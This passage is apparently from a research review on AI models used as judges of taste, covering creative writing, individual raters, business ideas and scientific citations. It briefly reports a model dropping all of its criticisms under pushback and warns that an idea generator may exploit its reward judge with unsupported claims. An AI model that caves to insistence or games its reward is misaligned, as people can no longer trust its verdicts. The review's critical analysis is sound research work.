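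These models are tiny by current standards, and a leading model would probably detect that a story's words were in random order. But a larger judge could have a milder version of the same problem and overrate a strange sentence that doesn't quite make sense. Scrambling the words of a few dozen stories is a quick way to check a small judge before using it. Passing this test isn't enough, because even when asked for the "better" story, none of these models could reliably identify a story written for a different prompt.

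A judge's taste for the unusual is also hard to test separately from its taste for quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the randomness of the writing model made its stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one story, a river on a map was described as having vanished centuries ago, but a paragraph later somebody must have erased it. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they picked the more predictable story as more creative in six. A judge that prefers predictable stories may therefore sometimes be right.

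### Do untrained readers reward showy prose?

A common complaint about AI fiction is that it is full of striking phrases with little meaning. In the Tumblr post *hydrogen jukeboxes*, nostalgebraist lists stylistic habits shared by DeepSeek's R1 and an unreleased OpenAI model, two unrelated models that were supposed to be good at creative writing. He calls one habit the "eyeball kick", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy effect that immediately catches the reader's attention. Typical examples join something abstract to something physical, as in "When the jar of Sam's laughter shattered".

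In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2026) blames the way such models probably learned to write. People with little training rated different styles, and the models adjusted towards whatever scored well. A model with limited ability, trained this way, learns a few tricks that impress a reader for half a second. Alexander argues that bad taste consists of such tricks, which are easy to produce, work well on undemanding audiences and become tiresome through overuse. If Alexander is right, a judge trained on quick ratings by untrained readers would learn to reward the tricks too.

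In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual phrases. In the main study, half the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from open models. A smaller follow-up added GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. A phrase counted as creative only if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. GPT-5's "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" failed the last requirement. The odds that a writer judged a phrase creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the *New Yorker* authors, although each model supplied only five passages.

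Rarity was a poor guide to creativity. Saakyan and colleagues measured how unusual each phrase was compared with trillions of words of training text. Writers judged phrases in the most unusual quarter to be not creative 91% of the time. Some plain phrases, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", counted as creative because of what they meant in the story.

AI judges were better at finding novel phrases than at finding ones that didn't fit. GPT-5, given worked examples, had an F1 score of 0.41 for novel phrases and 0.14 for ill-fitting ones, compared with 0.10 and 0.02 for random picks. The scores are low partly because a perfect score would require predicting each writer's personal reactions. Still, a judge that can detect novelty but misses most ill-fitting phrases is likely to overrate a striking phrase that doesn't suit the piece.

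The evidence is weaker for the claim that untrained readers are more easily impressed than experts. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the novel and misfitting phrases in pairs of texts that people had already compared. In one set, three expert writers had chosen between a trained writer's and a language model's imitations of famous authors. In the other, visitors to LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, had chosen between texts by two models.

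Experts tended to prefer the text with more novel phrases. The public did too, but the estimated effect was a third as large (0.21 compared with 0.63) and could be due to chance. The public also preferred texts with fewer misfits, which made no measurable difference to the experts' choices. These results are roughly the opposite of what one would expect if untrained readers were more easily impressed by showy effects than experts were.

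This test has several flaws. The gap between 0.21 and 0.63 is small enough to be due to chance. The experts always chose between a person and a model, while the public chose between two models, so the two groups never judged the same texts. GPT-5 did the counting, and it has a poor record on misfits, so that part of the comparison is unreliable. It may also have counted some eyeball kicks as novel phrases.

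LitBench provides a second comparison, because its reward model was trained entirely on Reddit votes. Fein and colleagues tested the model on five sets of writing preferences collected by other researchers, mostly with expert labels. It chose correctly on 67% of pairs in the set of imitations, 54% in the set of public choices from LMArena, and between 47% and 50% in the other three. The low scores may be due to AI-written and edited text, which looks very different from the stories the model was trained on. A difference between Reddit's taste and experts' taste would not explain the low score on the public's choices.

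Training on experts' work gives somewhat better results. Saakyan and colleagues also tried reward models that other researchers had trained on AI drafts and professional writers' edits of them. Passages that these models scored higher contained more phrases that the 26 writers judged creative and fewer that they thought out of place. This supports using experts' labels for fiction, but doesn't show how a model trained on the public's verdicts on the same drafts would have done. Another option is to fit a judge to one reader, which avoids averaging different tastes.

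Better raters may not solve overuse. Alexander concedes that many of R1's flashy lines make sense and are irritating mainly because they come every few sentences. A rater can notice that within a story, but even an expert who reads one pair at a time can't see that the same model has put echoes, whispers and heartbeats into its last hundred stories. A judge trained on that expert's choices would miss it too. To catch this kind of repetition, a team would need people or judges to compare whole batches of a model's stories.

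## One person's taste or a shared standard: judges fitted to individuals

A judge fitted to one reader only has to predict that reader's verdicts, so it doesn't need a standard that everybody shares. Suppose five people compare plain and playful captions for the museum's harbour painting. Three always prefer the plain captions, and two always prefer the playful ones. A judge that learns the majority's verdicts is always right for the first three and always wrong for the other two, so it agrees with individuals 60% of the time. This looks like the effect of noisy labels, but more labels from the same people wouldn't help, whereas five judges, each fitted to one person, could all reach 100%.

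Fitting a judge to one person works only if that person's disagreements with others are stable enough to predict. If the two dissenters had chosen carelessly, their past verdicts would contain nothing for the judge to learn.

### Learning from a person's own record

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies. The annotators chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other, with the option to answer "neutral" in both. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator gave 100 verdicts per task, for 4,200 in total. Software logged their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. The annotators then watched a replay of their work and explained each verdict aloud.

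Their method, PersonaJudge, prompts a model with one to eight of a person's past verdicts and asks it to judge a new pair of replies as that person would. The model first predicts whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which reply they would choose. He and colleagues tested four models, all now old, on 60 pairs per person that were not used as examples. The table shows how often the models gave the person's actual verdict, averaged over the models and the number of examples. Random guessing would get 33%.

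| What the examples contained | More harmless (%) | More helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Verdicts | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Verdicts and interface log | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Verdicts, interface log and spoken reasons | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |

Spoken reasons helped most, but they took about five minutes per pair, compared with one minute for a verdict. The interface log took no extra time to collect, but it made the predictions worse. Accuracy stopped rising after about four examples.

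He and colleagues recommend combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight verdicts and their reasons. This combination raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose it from 64 combinations using the same pairs on which they measured its accuracy.

The models learned something about particular people. Examples from the person being predicted gave 47.7% and 51.5% on the two tasks, while examples from other annotators gave 45.0% and 47.1%. But PersonaJudge did not reliably beat the much simpler method of always guessing the person's most common answer. It did 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and both differences could be due to chance. PersonaJudge balanced the examples between neutral and other verdicts wherever possible, so the model couldn't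 see how often the person chose neutral. Adding that number to the prompt would be an easy improvement to try.

The hardest verdicts to predict are the roughly one in five that went against the majority of the three people who judged the pair. A judge that predicts the majority gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got 37% of them right on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. He and colleagues count this as a real but modest sign that it captures individuals, but it is barely better than guessing among three answers. The majority's verdict matched the individual's on nearly 80% of all pairs, partly because the individual's own vote counts towards the majority. On these data, better modelling of what people agree on would improve predictions far more than better modelling of their differences.

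PersonaJudge also did worst with annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues. These annotators have the most to gain from a judge fitted to them. On helpfulness, it also did badly with annotators who often answered "neutral".

### Written preferences and a "curiosity" score

*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns a person's verdicts into written preferences. For each type of task, such as writing or mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 reads ten pairs of answers that the person has judged and, for each pair, writes a statement of why the person might have preferred one answer. The software tries these statements on the same ten pairs and keeps the set that best reproduces the person's choices. For a new pair, the judge gives one verdict under each statement in that set, and the majority decides.

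With three annotators and eight types of task, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 66.9% to 72.8% (guessing would get 50%). Three other models gained between seven and nine points. Part of the gain may come from taking a majority of several verdicts, which can improve accuracy even without information about the person. One of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 15 points on coding but only six on creative writing, which suggests that the statements also gave it general information about what makes a good answer.

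*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues at Adobe, 2025) used 48 stories, each with yes-or-no verdicts from three experts on five aspects of creativity. The researchers trained one model to measure how much an expert's explanation changes its prediction of the verdict. They gave this measure, which they call a curiosity score, and the story to a second model that predicts the expert's verdict. For a model with 7 billion parameters, agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.43, compared with 0.17 after ordinary training on the verdicts and explanations.

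This result is hard to trust because the formula for the score includes the expert's explanation of the verdict that the judge has to predict. An explanation such as "the ending is a cliché" reveals the verdict. The description of the finished judge lists only the story and the question as inputs, so it's unclear how the judge could calculate the score for a story that the expert hasn't yet discussed.

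### Strictness and taste

A fitted judge might learn only how strictly a person marks. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 product ideas that AI systems had derived from patents. One idea was to use a patented screen-customisation method for electronic medical records. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A judge with that expert's past scores in its prompt also gave it 2, while a judge with other experts' scores gave it 4. The two judges described the idea similarly and differed mainly in how much novelty they required.

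Ranking the ideas removes differences in strictness, so Hirota and colleagues also measured what percentage of the ideas in an expert's top half were in the judge's top half. Random choice would give about 50%.

| Quality | Examples from other experts (%) | Examples from the same expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 46 | 62 |
| Market size | 49 | 67 |
| Specificity | 59 | 64 |
| User need | 61 | 62 |
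| Competitive advantage | 66 | 64 |
| Innovativeness | 68 | 56 |

The large gains on technical validity and market size suggest that experts differ in more than strictness. But on innovativeness, which is probably the closest of the six qualities to taste, other experts' examples worked better than the expert's own. Experts also agreed more about innovativeness than about most of the other qualities, and when people share a standard, a judge can learn it from anyone's verdicts. The figures come without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

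### Nine experts and how far a model could follow them

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at individual experts, using the same kind of business ideas. The nine experts were three specialists in language processing and six IT professionals. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and it had to match the expert's score exactly.

Lin and colleagues compared four methods. The first was a prompt with the scoring instructions, and the second added a few of the expert's scores as examples. The third, fine-tuning, trained the model on the expert's scores. The fourth, model editing, changes a few of the model's weights directly. Engineers developed it to correct single facts, but Lin and colleagues used it to insert a few of the expert's scores and the expert's professional background.

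| Expert | Prompt only (%) | With examples (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 34 | 34 |
| B | 23 | 44 | 44 | 32 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 29 | 23 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 46 | 20 |
| E | 18 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| F | 15 | 23 | 28 | 28 |
| G | 15 | 19 | 31 | 32 |
| H | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| I | 14 | 22 | 34 | 39 |

Some experts were much easier to predict than others. Lin and colleagues conclude that an expert is harder to match the more their scoring differs from the untuned model's. Their table only partly supports this. The untuned model was right about expert D just 9% of the time, yet D became the most predictable of the nine, while the model's accuracy for expert E started at 18% and never rose above 23%.

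All these numbers are low. The untuned model matched an expert only 16% of the time on average, while random guessing would match 20% to 25% of the time if the scales had four or five points, as they did in Hirota and colleagues' study. During editing, the model's accuracy averaged 33% to 36% on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% to 10% on competitive advantage, user need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think the second group requires outside knowledge and value judgements, which may be true, but market size also requires outside knowledge. Accuracy so far below guessing suggests the model kept giving marks the experts rarely used.

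The experts had also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for scoring some sample ideas. Editing usually worked best with the background alone. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, and so did adding both the criteria and the reasons. Accuracy rose only for expert A, by about two points. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of an expert's judgement is hard to put into words. They also note that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring the ideas, so their stated criteria may be rationalisations.

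In PersonaJudge, by contrast, people's reasons were the most useful information. Its annotators explained each verdict while watching themselves reach it, and the model's input included each explanation with the pair it was about. Critique shadowing also attaches the expert's reasons to particular cases. General statements of criteria may be less useful because they leave out how the expert applies them. The two studies also used different models and methods, so this explanation needs a direct test in which the same experts give both kinds of reasons to the same model.

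One example edit raised average accuracy from 16% to 22%, and six raised it to 25%, but further edits brought no steady improvement. The average gain from a single edit ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which one was used.

About three months later, the experts rescored some of the ideas. Of the new scores, 37.5% were the same as before, 37.5% were one point higher, and 25% were one point lower. All three figures are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight scores. If a larger sample gave the same result, a perfect copy of an expert's first scores would match the second set only 37.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's average of 33% would look quite good. But the experts' scores never changed by more than one point, while the edited model missed by two or more in 42% of cases.

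This is criteria drift over months instead of minutes, and it limits how accurate any fitted judge can be. He and colleagues didn't have annotators repeat any verdicts, so nobody knows how close PersonaJudge came to its limit. Having the person relabel some items, as Google's guide advises for a lone expert, would show how much of a fitted judge's error comes from the person's inconsistency, though a week's gap may be too short.

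### Professional taste as training data

Companies already use professionals' taste to train models, and most public information about this comes from the companies themselves. Figma, which makes design software, trains models on examples its own designers picked out as "great" or merely "good", as its AI research lead explained in Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*. Telling great from good is harder than spotting bad work. When the LMCA team tuned its judge of arguments, most of the improvement came from spotting bad work.

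Taste Labs, a start-up with $18.5 million in funding, sells preference data, rubrics and test environments to AI developers, beginning with design. According to AI Engineer's *AI training data and design evaluation infrastructure*, it vets people for aesthetic judgement, and those people nominate others. Like Hume's panel of critics, this network has the problem of who picks the first members. People also tend to nominate those whose taste they like, so strong agreement within the network would be weak evidence that anyone outside it shares the same standard. The founder, Thais Castello Branco, wants to raise the quality of AI design without imposing one style, according to Solo Founders' *We're going to get used to slop and start thinking it's normal*.

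Avoiding a single style may be difficult. Anthropic released Claude Design in April 2026, and Fast Company says its particular look is already spreading across the internet. Surge has poets and other professionals compare models' outputs. Nick Heiner, who works there, says the result depends on the taste of both the experts and the people who run the project. Those running the project choose the experts, write the instructions and decide whose verdicts count for more.

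Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, thinks models with taste are inevitable "very soon", but Ben Huffman, whose company Contra also supplies developers with professionals' feedback, doubts that a model can ever have taste. Fast Company's article contains no measurements that would help decide between these views. The companies could provide evidence by testing whether their models' choices match those of respected designers who had no part in the training.

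### What the critics say is missing

In *Why We Like Things*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Nguyen admits that her education as a designer sounds like the training of a model. She looked at thousands of images and then got feedback from teachers and colleagues. But she thinks selectivity matters more than scale. Her favourite short-story writers have read far fewer books than Claude, and she still prefers their stories. People also learn from sources that seem irrelevant, as she did when she studied 1990s Belgian fashion while designing software. And they pick up tastes from people they love. Nguyen began ordering cardamom pastries after living with a girlfriend who had grown up speaking Swedish.

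Her deepest argument comes from Hannah Arendt's reading of Immanuel Kant. On this reading, someone who calls something beautiful does more than report a private liking. They imagine how others would respond and try to persuade them, but since no proof can force agreement, they can only "woo the consent of everyone else", as Kant put it. If that is right, a judge that predicts Nguyen's verdicts perfectly still lacks her taste, because it has no response of its own to defend. It would also be tied to her past, and nothing in her record from before she met her girlfriend hinted at the pastries.

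The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen quotes, disagrees that taste is one of the last things unique to humans, because language models already learn judgements of taste from criticism and from people's ratings. Nguyen's evidence from fiction also concerns how well models write rather than how well they judge stories, and a reader can recognise a good story without being able to write one.

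Chayka, in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, describes a Times poll in which nearly half of the participants preferred AI-written passages to passages from well-known literature. Popularity doesn't settle the matter, because the result could mean that the models write very well or, as Chayka suggests, that life online has damaged people's ability to judge. Two other tests would be more informative. The first is to fit a judge to one person's verdicts and, a year later, compare its predictions of that person's new enthusiasms with a close friend's. If the friend did much better, that would support Nguyen's view that taste grows through other people. The second is to give readers who dislike a story a case for it, written by either a critic or a model, without telling them which. If the model's case changed as many minds as the critic's, and they stayed changed a month later, it would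 be hard to maintain that models can't take part in the kind of persuasion Kant described.

An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge makes a different objection and defines taste by what a person rejects. Tolstoy found *Hamlet* repulsive and tedious, and Nabokov dismissed Dostoevsky, Hemingway and Faulkner. The essay argues that people with taste find most things intolerable and don't change their minds to please anyone, whereas an AI company loses customers if its assistant despises what they love. The writer sent the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and withdrew all five when the writer pushed back.

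Judges often reject too little. One gave every AI-written story top marks for creativity. Fitting a judge to one user might make this worse, because its scores could never show that the user's taste is bad.

But the obstacle the essay describes is commercial, and the essay grants that AI is "not intrinsically incapable" of taste. A reader replied that the essay had in effect explained how to make a model with taste, which is to let the model be opinionated. The obstacle is also smaller for judges than for assistants. Nobody flatters or argues with Netflix's judge when it fails a synopsis, and Netflix benefits when the judge rejects bad synopses.

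The exchange with Fable is also weak evidence. By the writer's account, none of the five criticisms survived scrutiny, so a good critic should have withdrawn them too. In a fairer test, a judge would reject a set of weak stories, and a tester would then challenge each verdict, sometimes with a good argument and sometimes with mere insistence. The essay is right about any judge that changes its verdict equally often in both cases. A judge that changes its verdict only in response to good arguments has the firmness the essay asks for, but the tester would still need experts' verdicts on the same stories to check that it was firm about the right ones.

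## Learning scientific taste from citations

A judge fitted to one person can learn only from that person's verdicts. Citation counts provide a much larger record of which papers researchers use. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge on these counts. Given the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, it predicts which has more citations. They then used it as the reward model for Scientific Thinker, a second model that proposes research ideas.

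Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure impact by the number of citations a paper is likely to collect over its lifetime, and treat citations as the research community's version of Hume's joint verdict of qualified critics. But Hume's critics compare works without prejudice, while a researcher may cite a paper only for background or to disagree with it. Experts' scores are closer to what Hume had in mind, but they yielded only 92 pairs for TASTE, while citations supply hundreds of thousands.

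### From 2.1 million papers to 720,341 pairs

The papers come from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it. Tong and colleagues found citation counts for 2.1 million papers posted through 2024. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so the team paired papers posted in the same narrow subject category at about the same time. In each pair, the paper with more citations counts as the preferred one.

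They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 20 and 12 citations passes because the gap is eight, or 40% of the higher count, while a pair with 100 and 80 fails because the gap is only 20%. This left 720,341 pairs, of which 83% are in physics and 10% in computer science.

The main test uses 1,000 pairs of papers that do not appear in the training data. The gap in each pair had to be at least 32 citations and at least 50%, so the test leaves out many of the closer pairs that the training data include.

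### Training the judge

Developers usually train a reward model on the choices of paid annotators. Tong and colleagues call their alternative Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, because the labels come from what a community does anyway. For each pair, the model makes eight attempts. In each one it writes out its reasoning and picks a paper, and it earns a reward of 1 for the right pick and 0 for the wrong one. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same pair:

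advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change. A rare success on a hard pair therefore has a large effect on training. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

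The reward depends only on which paper the model picks, so choosing the right paper for a silly reason is rewarded as much as choosing it for a good one. Netflix, by contrast, counted right answers with bad reasons as errors when tuning its rubric.

### How well it predicts citations

The table shows the percentage of pairs that four models got right before and after this training.

| Model | Main test, before | Main test, after | 2025 papers, before | 2025 papers, after |
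|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |

A judge can score 5.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a single comparison, because it sees each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and gets credit only if it picks the right paper both times. Under this rule, a judge that always answers "A" scores zero. One that flips a coin each time scores 25%, and one that picks the right paper 70% of the time, independently in each order, scores 49%. The smallest model was mostly responding to position, and much of its gain probably came from learning not to. The larger models started with less position bias, so their gains are better evidence that they learned something about papers.

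The strongest general model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6% on the main test. The 30B judge's lead is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%), and the judge was ahead in mathematics and in physics, the field with most of the training data. In the first version of the work, whose results are still on the project page, Tong and colleagues reported that their judge led Gemini 3 Pro by almost five points (80.6% to 75.7%). The test seems to have changed between versions, since the untrained 30B model's score also rose, from 66.3% to 69.7%. Newer general models may well be ahead. The result is still useful, because a small model that matches a large one is much cheaper to run millions of times as a reward model.

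The 904 pairs from 2025 test whether the judge just remembers famous papers. For a stricter test, Tong and colleagues used papers posted between September and December 2025, after the untrained 30B model was released. Training raised accuracy on those papers from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory can't explain the gain. However, the citation counts date from July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to 19 months old, so they measure early attention. A paper that the field takes ten years to appreciate would count as a loser.

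### Other fields and other measures

Training only on computer science papers also improved the judge in other fields. The 30B model rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. The fully trained version rose from 65.0% to 70.6% on biology papers from another website, bioRxiv, but that test had 160 pairs, so the gain was only nine pairs.

Two further tests replaced citations with a different label. The first used reviewers' scores from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and the 30B judge's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. Reviewers score a paper before most researchers could cite it, so this suggests that the judge learned more than which papers become popular. The pairs were easy, though, because Tong and colleagues kept only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores. Half the pairs were more than six points apart on a ten-point scale.

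The second label was the Altmetric score, which counts mentions in social media, news, blogs and policy documents. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues present this as another successful transfer, but they note that Altmetric measures attention, not scientific quality. The judge may therefore have learned partly what makes a paper attract notice.

### Training a model to propose ideas

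Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. No citation count exists for a paper that nobody has written, so the reward comes from Scientific Judge. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other in a round robin. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas there are six comparisons, which might turn out like this:

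| Idea | Beats | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 3/3 = 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C and D | 2/3 = 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | None | 0/3 = 0.00 | −1.34 |

The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The best of four dull ideas therefore gets the same reward as the best of four brilliant ones. This keeps the training signal strong throughout, but the reward can't show whether the ideas are improving overall. In the actual training, the model wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers, which took 28 comparisons per paper.

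To test the result, Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained models each propose an idea for each of 200 papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on each pair of ideas, and the trained 30B Thinker won 81.5% of the time. Its average win rate against ideas by those three models rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. It won more than half the time against GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but only 43% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro.

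No person judged the ideas or carried them out. The three models had to predict which paper would have the higher citation count, the same question Scientific Judge was trained to answer. So the finding is that a model trained to score well with one predictor of citations also scores well with three others. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it scored 84.4% on their main test, but that test used real papers, whose abstracts usually report results. An abstract for an imaginary paper can contain any claim, and a model may learn to exploit that during training.

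Most of the 30B Thinker's improvement came from training against a judge, even one that had not been trained on citations. With an untrained 4B model as the judge during training, the Thinker won 73.0% of the time. Training that judge on citations added 8.5 points.

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) also built an idea generator on a citation predictor and used a language model as the judge, which favoured their ideas by four to three. Human evaluations of other models' ideas are less favourable. In *IdeaTaste*, experts rated models' proposals below real papers, and the proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers published the following year. They came much closer on which problems to study than on how to solve them. *IdeaTaste* did not test Scientific Thinker, but blinded experts could compare its ideas with the untrained model's for a modest sum.

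### Why TastyBench found so little

*TastyBench* also measures taste by citations, but its team found that leading models were poor at predicting them. The team started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 that proposed new training algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citations per month over their first 15 months.

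A language model then reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the ideas in pairs, and the team turned the models' choices into a ranking. All three did about equally badly. Telling them that citations were all that mattered made no difference, and giving them summaries of 300 to 400 words helped little. Gemini's score rose to 0.525 (a perfect ranking would score 1) when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

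The contrast with GPT-5.4's 81.6% probably comes more from the tests than the models. TastyBench's papers are all on one narrow topic, so a judge can't do well just by recognising fashionable topics. The papers are also all fairly successful, and the ranking includes near-ties that Tong and colleagues would have dropped. Most importantly, TastyBench's judges didn't see the papers' results. Scientific Judge reads abstracts of finished papers, and knowing that a method worked, which someone choosing what to work on next can't know, helps a lot in predicting whether people will cite the paper.

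TastyBench is weak evidence by itself. With 38 papers, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3, and the TastyBench team tested neither human researchers nor a model trained for the task. A better test would remove the results from the abstracts in Tong and colleagues' 2025 pairs, to show how much of the 83.1% depends on those results.

### What citations measure besides quality

Citations carry information about quality. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citation counts with the scores that experts gave 87,739 journal articles in Britain's national research assessment. The correlation was positive in every field, from close to zero in some to 0.57 in chemistry. Most of Scientific Judge's training pairs come from physics, where the correlation was consistently among the highest, so citations are a relatively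 good guide for those pairs. In mathematics the correlation was about 0.35. Universities submitted only their better work, which probably lowers all these figures.

Even among the 25 most cited articles in each field, at least one didn't receive the top score. Thelwall and colleagues explain that citations reflect influence on other scientists better than rigour, originality or benefit to society. Researchers also cite friends, editors and well-known names, and papers with many citations attract more because people keep coming across them.

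Replication studies, which repeat published experiments, provide a harsher test. *Pandora's Box* describes three projects that repeated studies from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Only 39% of the psychology results held up, and about 60% of the others. The studies that failed to replicate had more citations than the ones that succeeded. Yet experts predicted the outcomes well beforehand, so they could see something in the studies that citation counts did not reflect. A judge trained on those counts would have learned to prefer the studies that failed.

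In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to Tong and colleagues' labels. They argue that citations take years to build up, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to anyone deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Scientific Judge is not given the authors or the journal, so any of these influences that leaves no trace in the title or abstract only adds noise to the labels. The influences it can detect are more harmful. In one example, it correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm called Group Sequence Policy Optimization, partly because such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for producing data. Several of the paper's authors also worked on the Qwen models, whose popularity could bring the algorithm citations regardless of its merits.

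Tong and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the judge relies only on signs of a famous professor or a popular topic. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same quarter and subject category. The second used 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, as measured by a text-embedding model. Training improved both Qwen3 models on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judge isn't relying only on those signs.

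The controls don't rule out other explanations. Two papers by the same professor can have very different co-authors, and one may have appeared in a more prestigious journal. Neither control accounts for bold wording or distinguishes a new dataset or piece of software, which people cite whenever they use it, from a deep result that few can build on. A good test would be to give the judge abstracts of studies that did and didn't replicate, because the ones that didn't are often cited more.

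Labels other than citations also have problems. Gong and colleagues trained models to predict the prestige of the journal that published a social science study, using only a short pitch without methods or results. In management, their best model placed 59.2% of pitches in the correct tier out of four, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of experienced editors and reviewers. But the tier also depends on how well the study was carried out, and prestige is one of the things that distort citations. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines seven measures into an "Academic Taste Index". Citations make up 29.5% of the index, journal prestige 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%, so adding authors from more countries can raise a paper's score.

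Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, don't use popularity. They show a model a project's goal and results and ask it to choose between the next step the project's authors proposed and a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models each saw 80 pairs in both orders, and chose the authors' step both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of them. Ten people, who saw each pair only once, chose it 61% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, so the results show what models prefer but not whose preferences are better.

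The choice of label also affects how good a judge looks. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested several ways of having a language model score conference papers. Ranking these methods by agreement with reviewers, citations or acceptance decisions gave three different orders. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations at 0.57, while the best method reached 0.38. This suggests that careful human reading is still a strong competitor, though it doesn't count against Scientific Judge, because the models tested were older and weren't trained on citations.

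### Predicting results instead of citations

An experiment's outcome doesn't depend on how famous its authors are. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to predict which of two AI methods would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both methods came from the same paper, so that the experimental conditions matched, and their descriptions included no results. The correct answer was the method that won on more benchmarks.

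They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search earlier papers. The trained model got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right, compared with about 52% before training. A pair again counted as right only if the model answered correctly in both orders, so 52% doesn't mean the untrained model was guessing at random.

Human experts found the task hard. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs in their own areas, and their majority vote was right on 22. The trained system was right on 29, a substantial lead but one of only seven pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 27.

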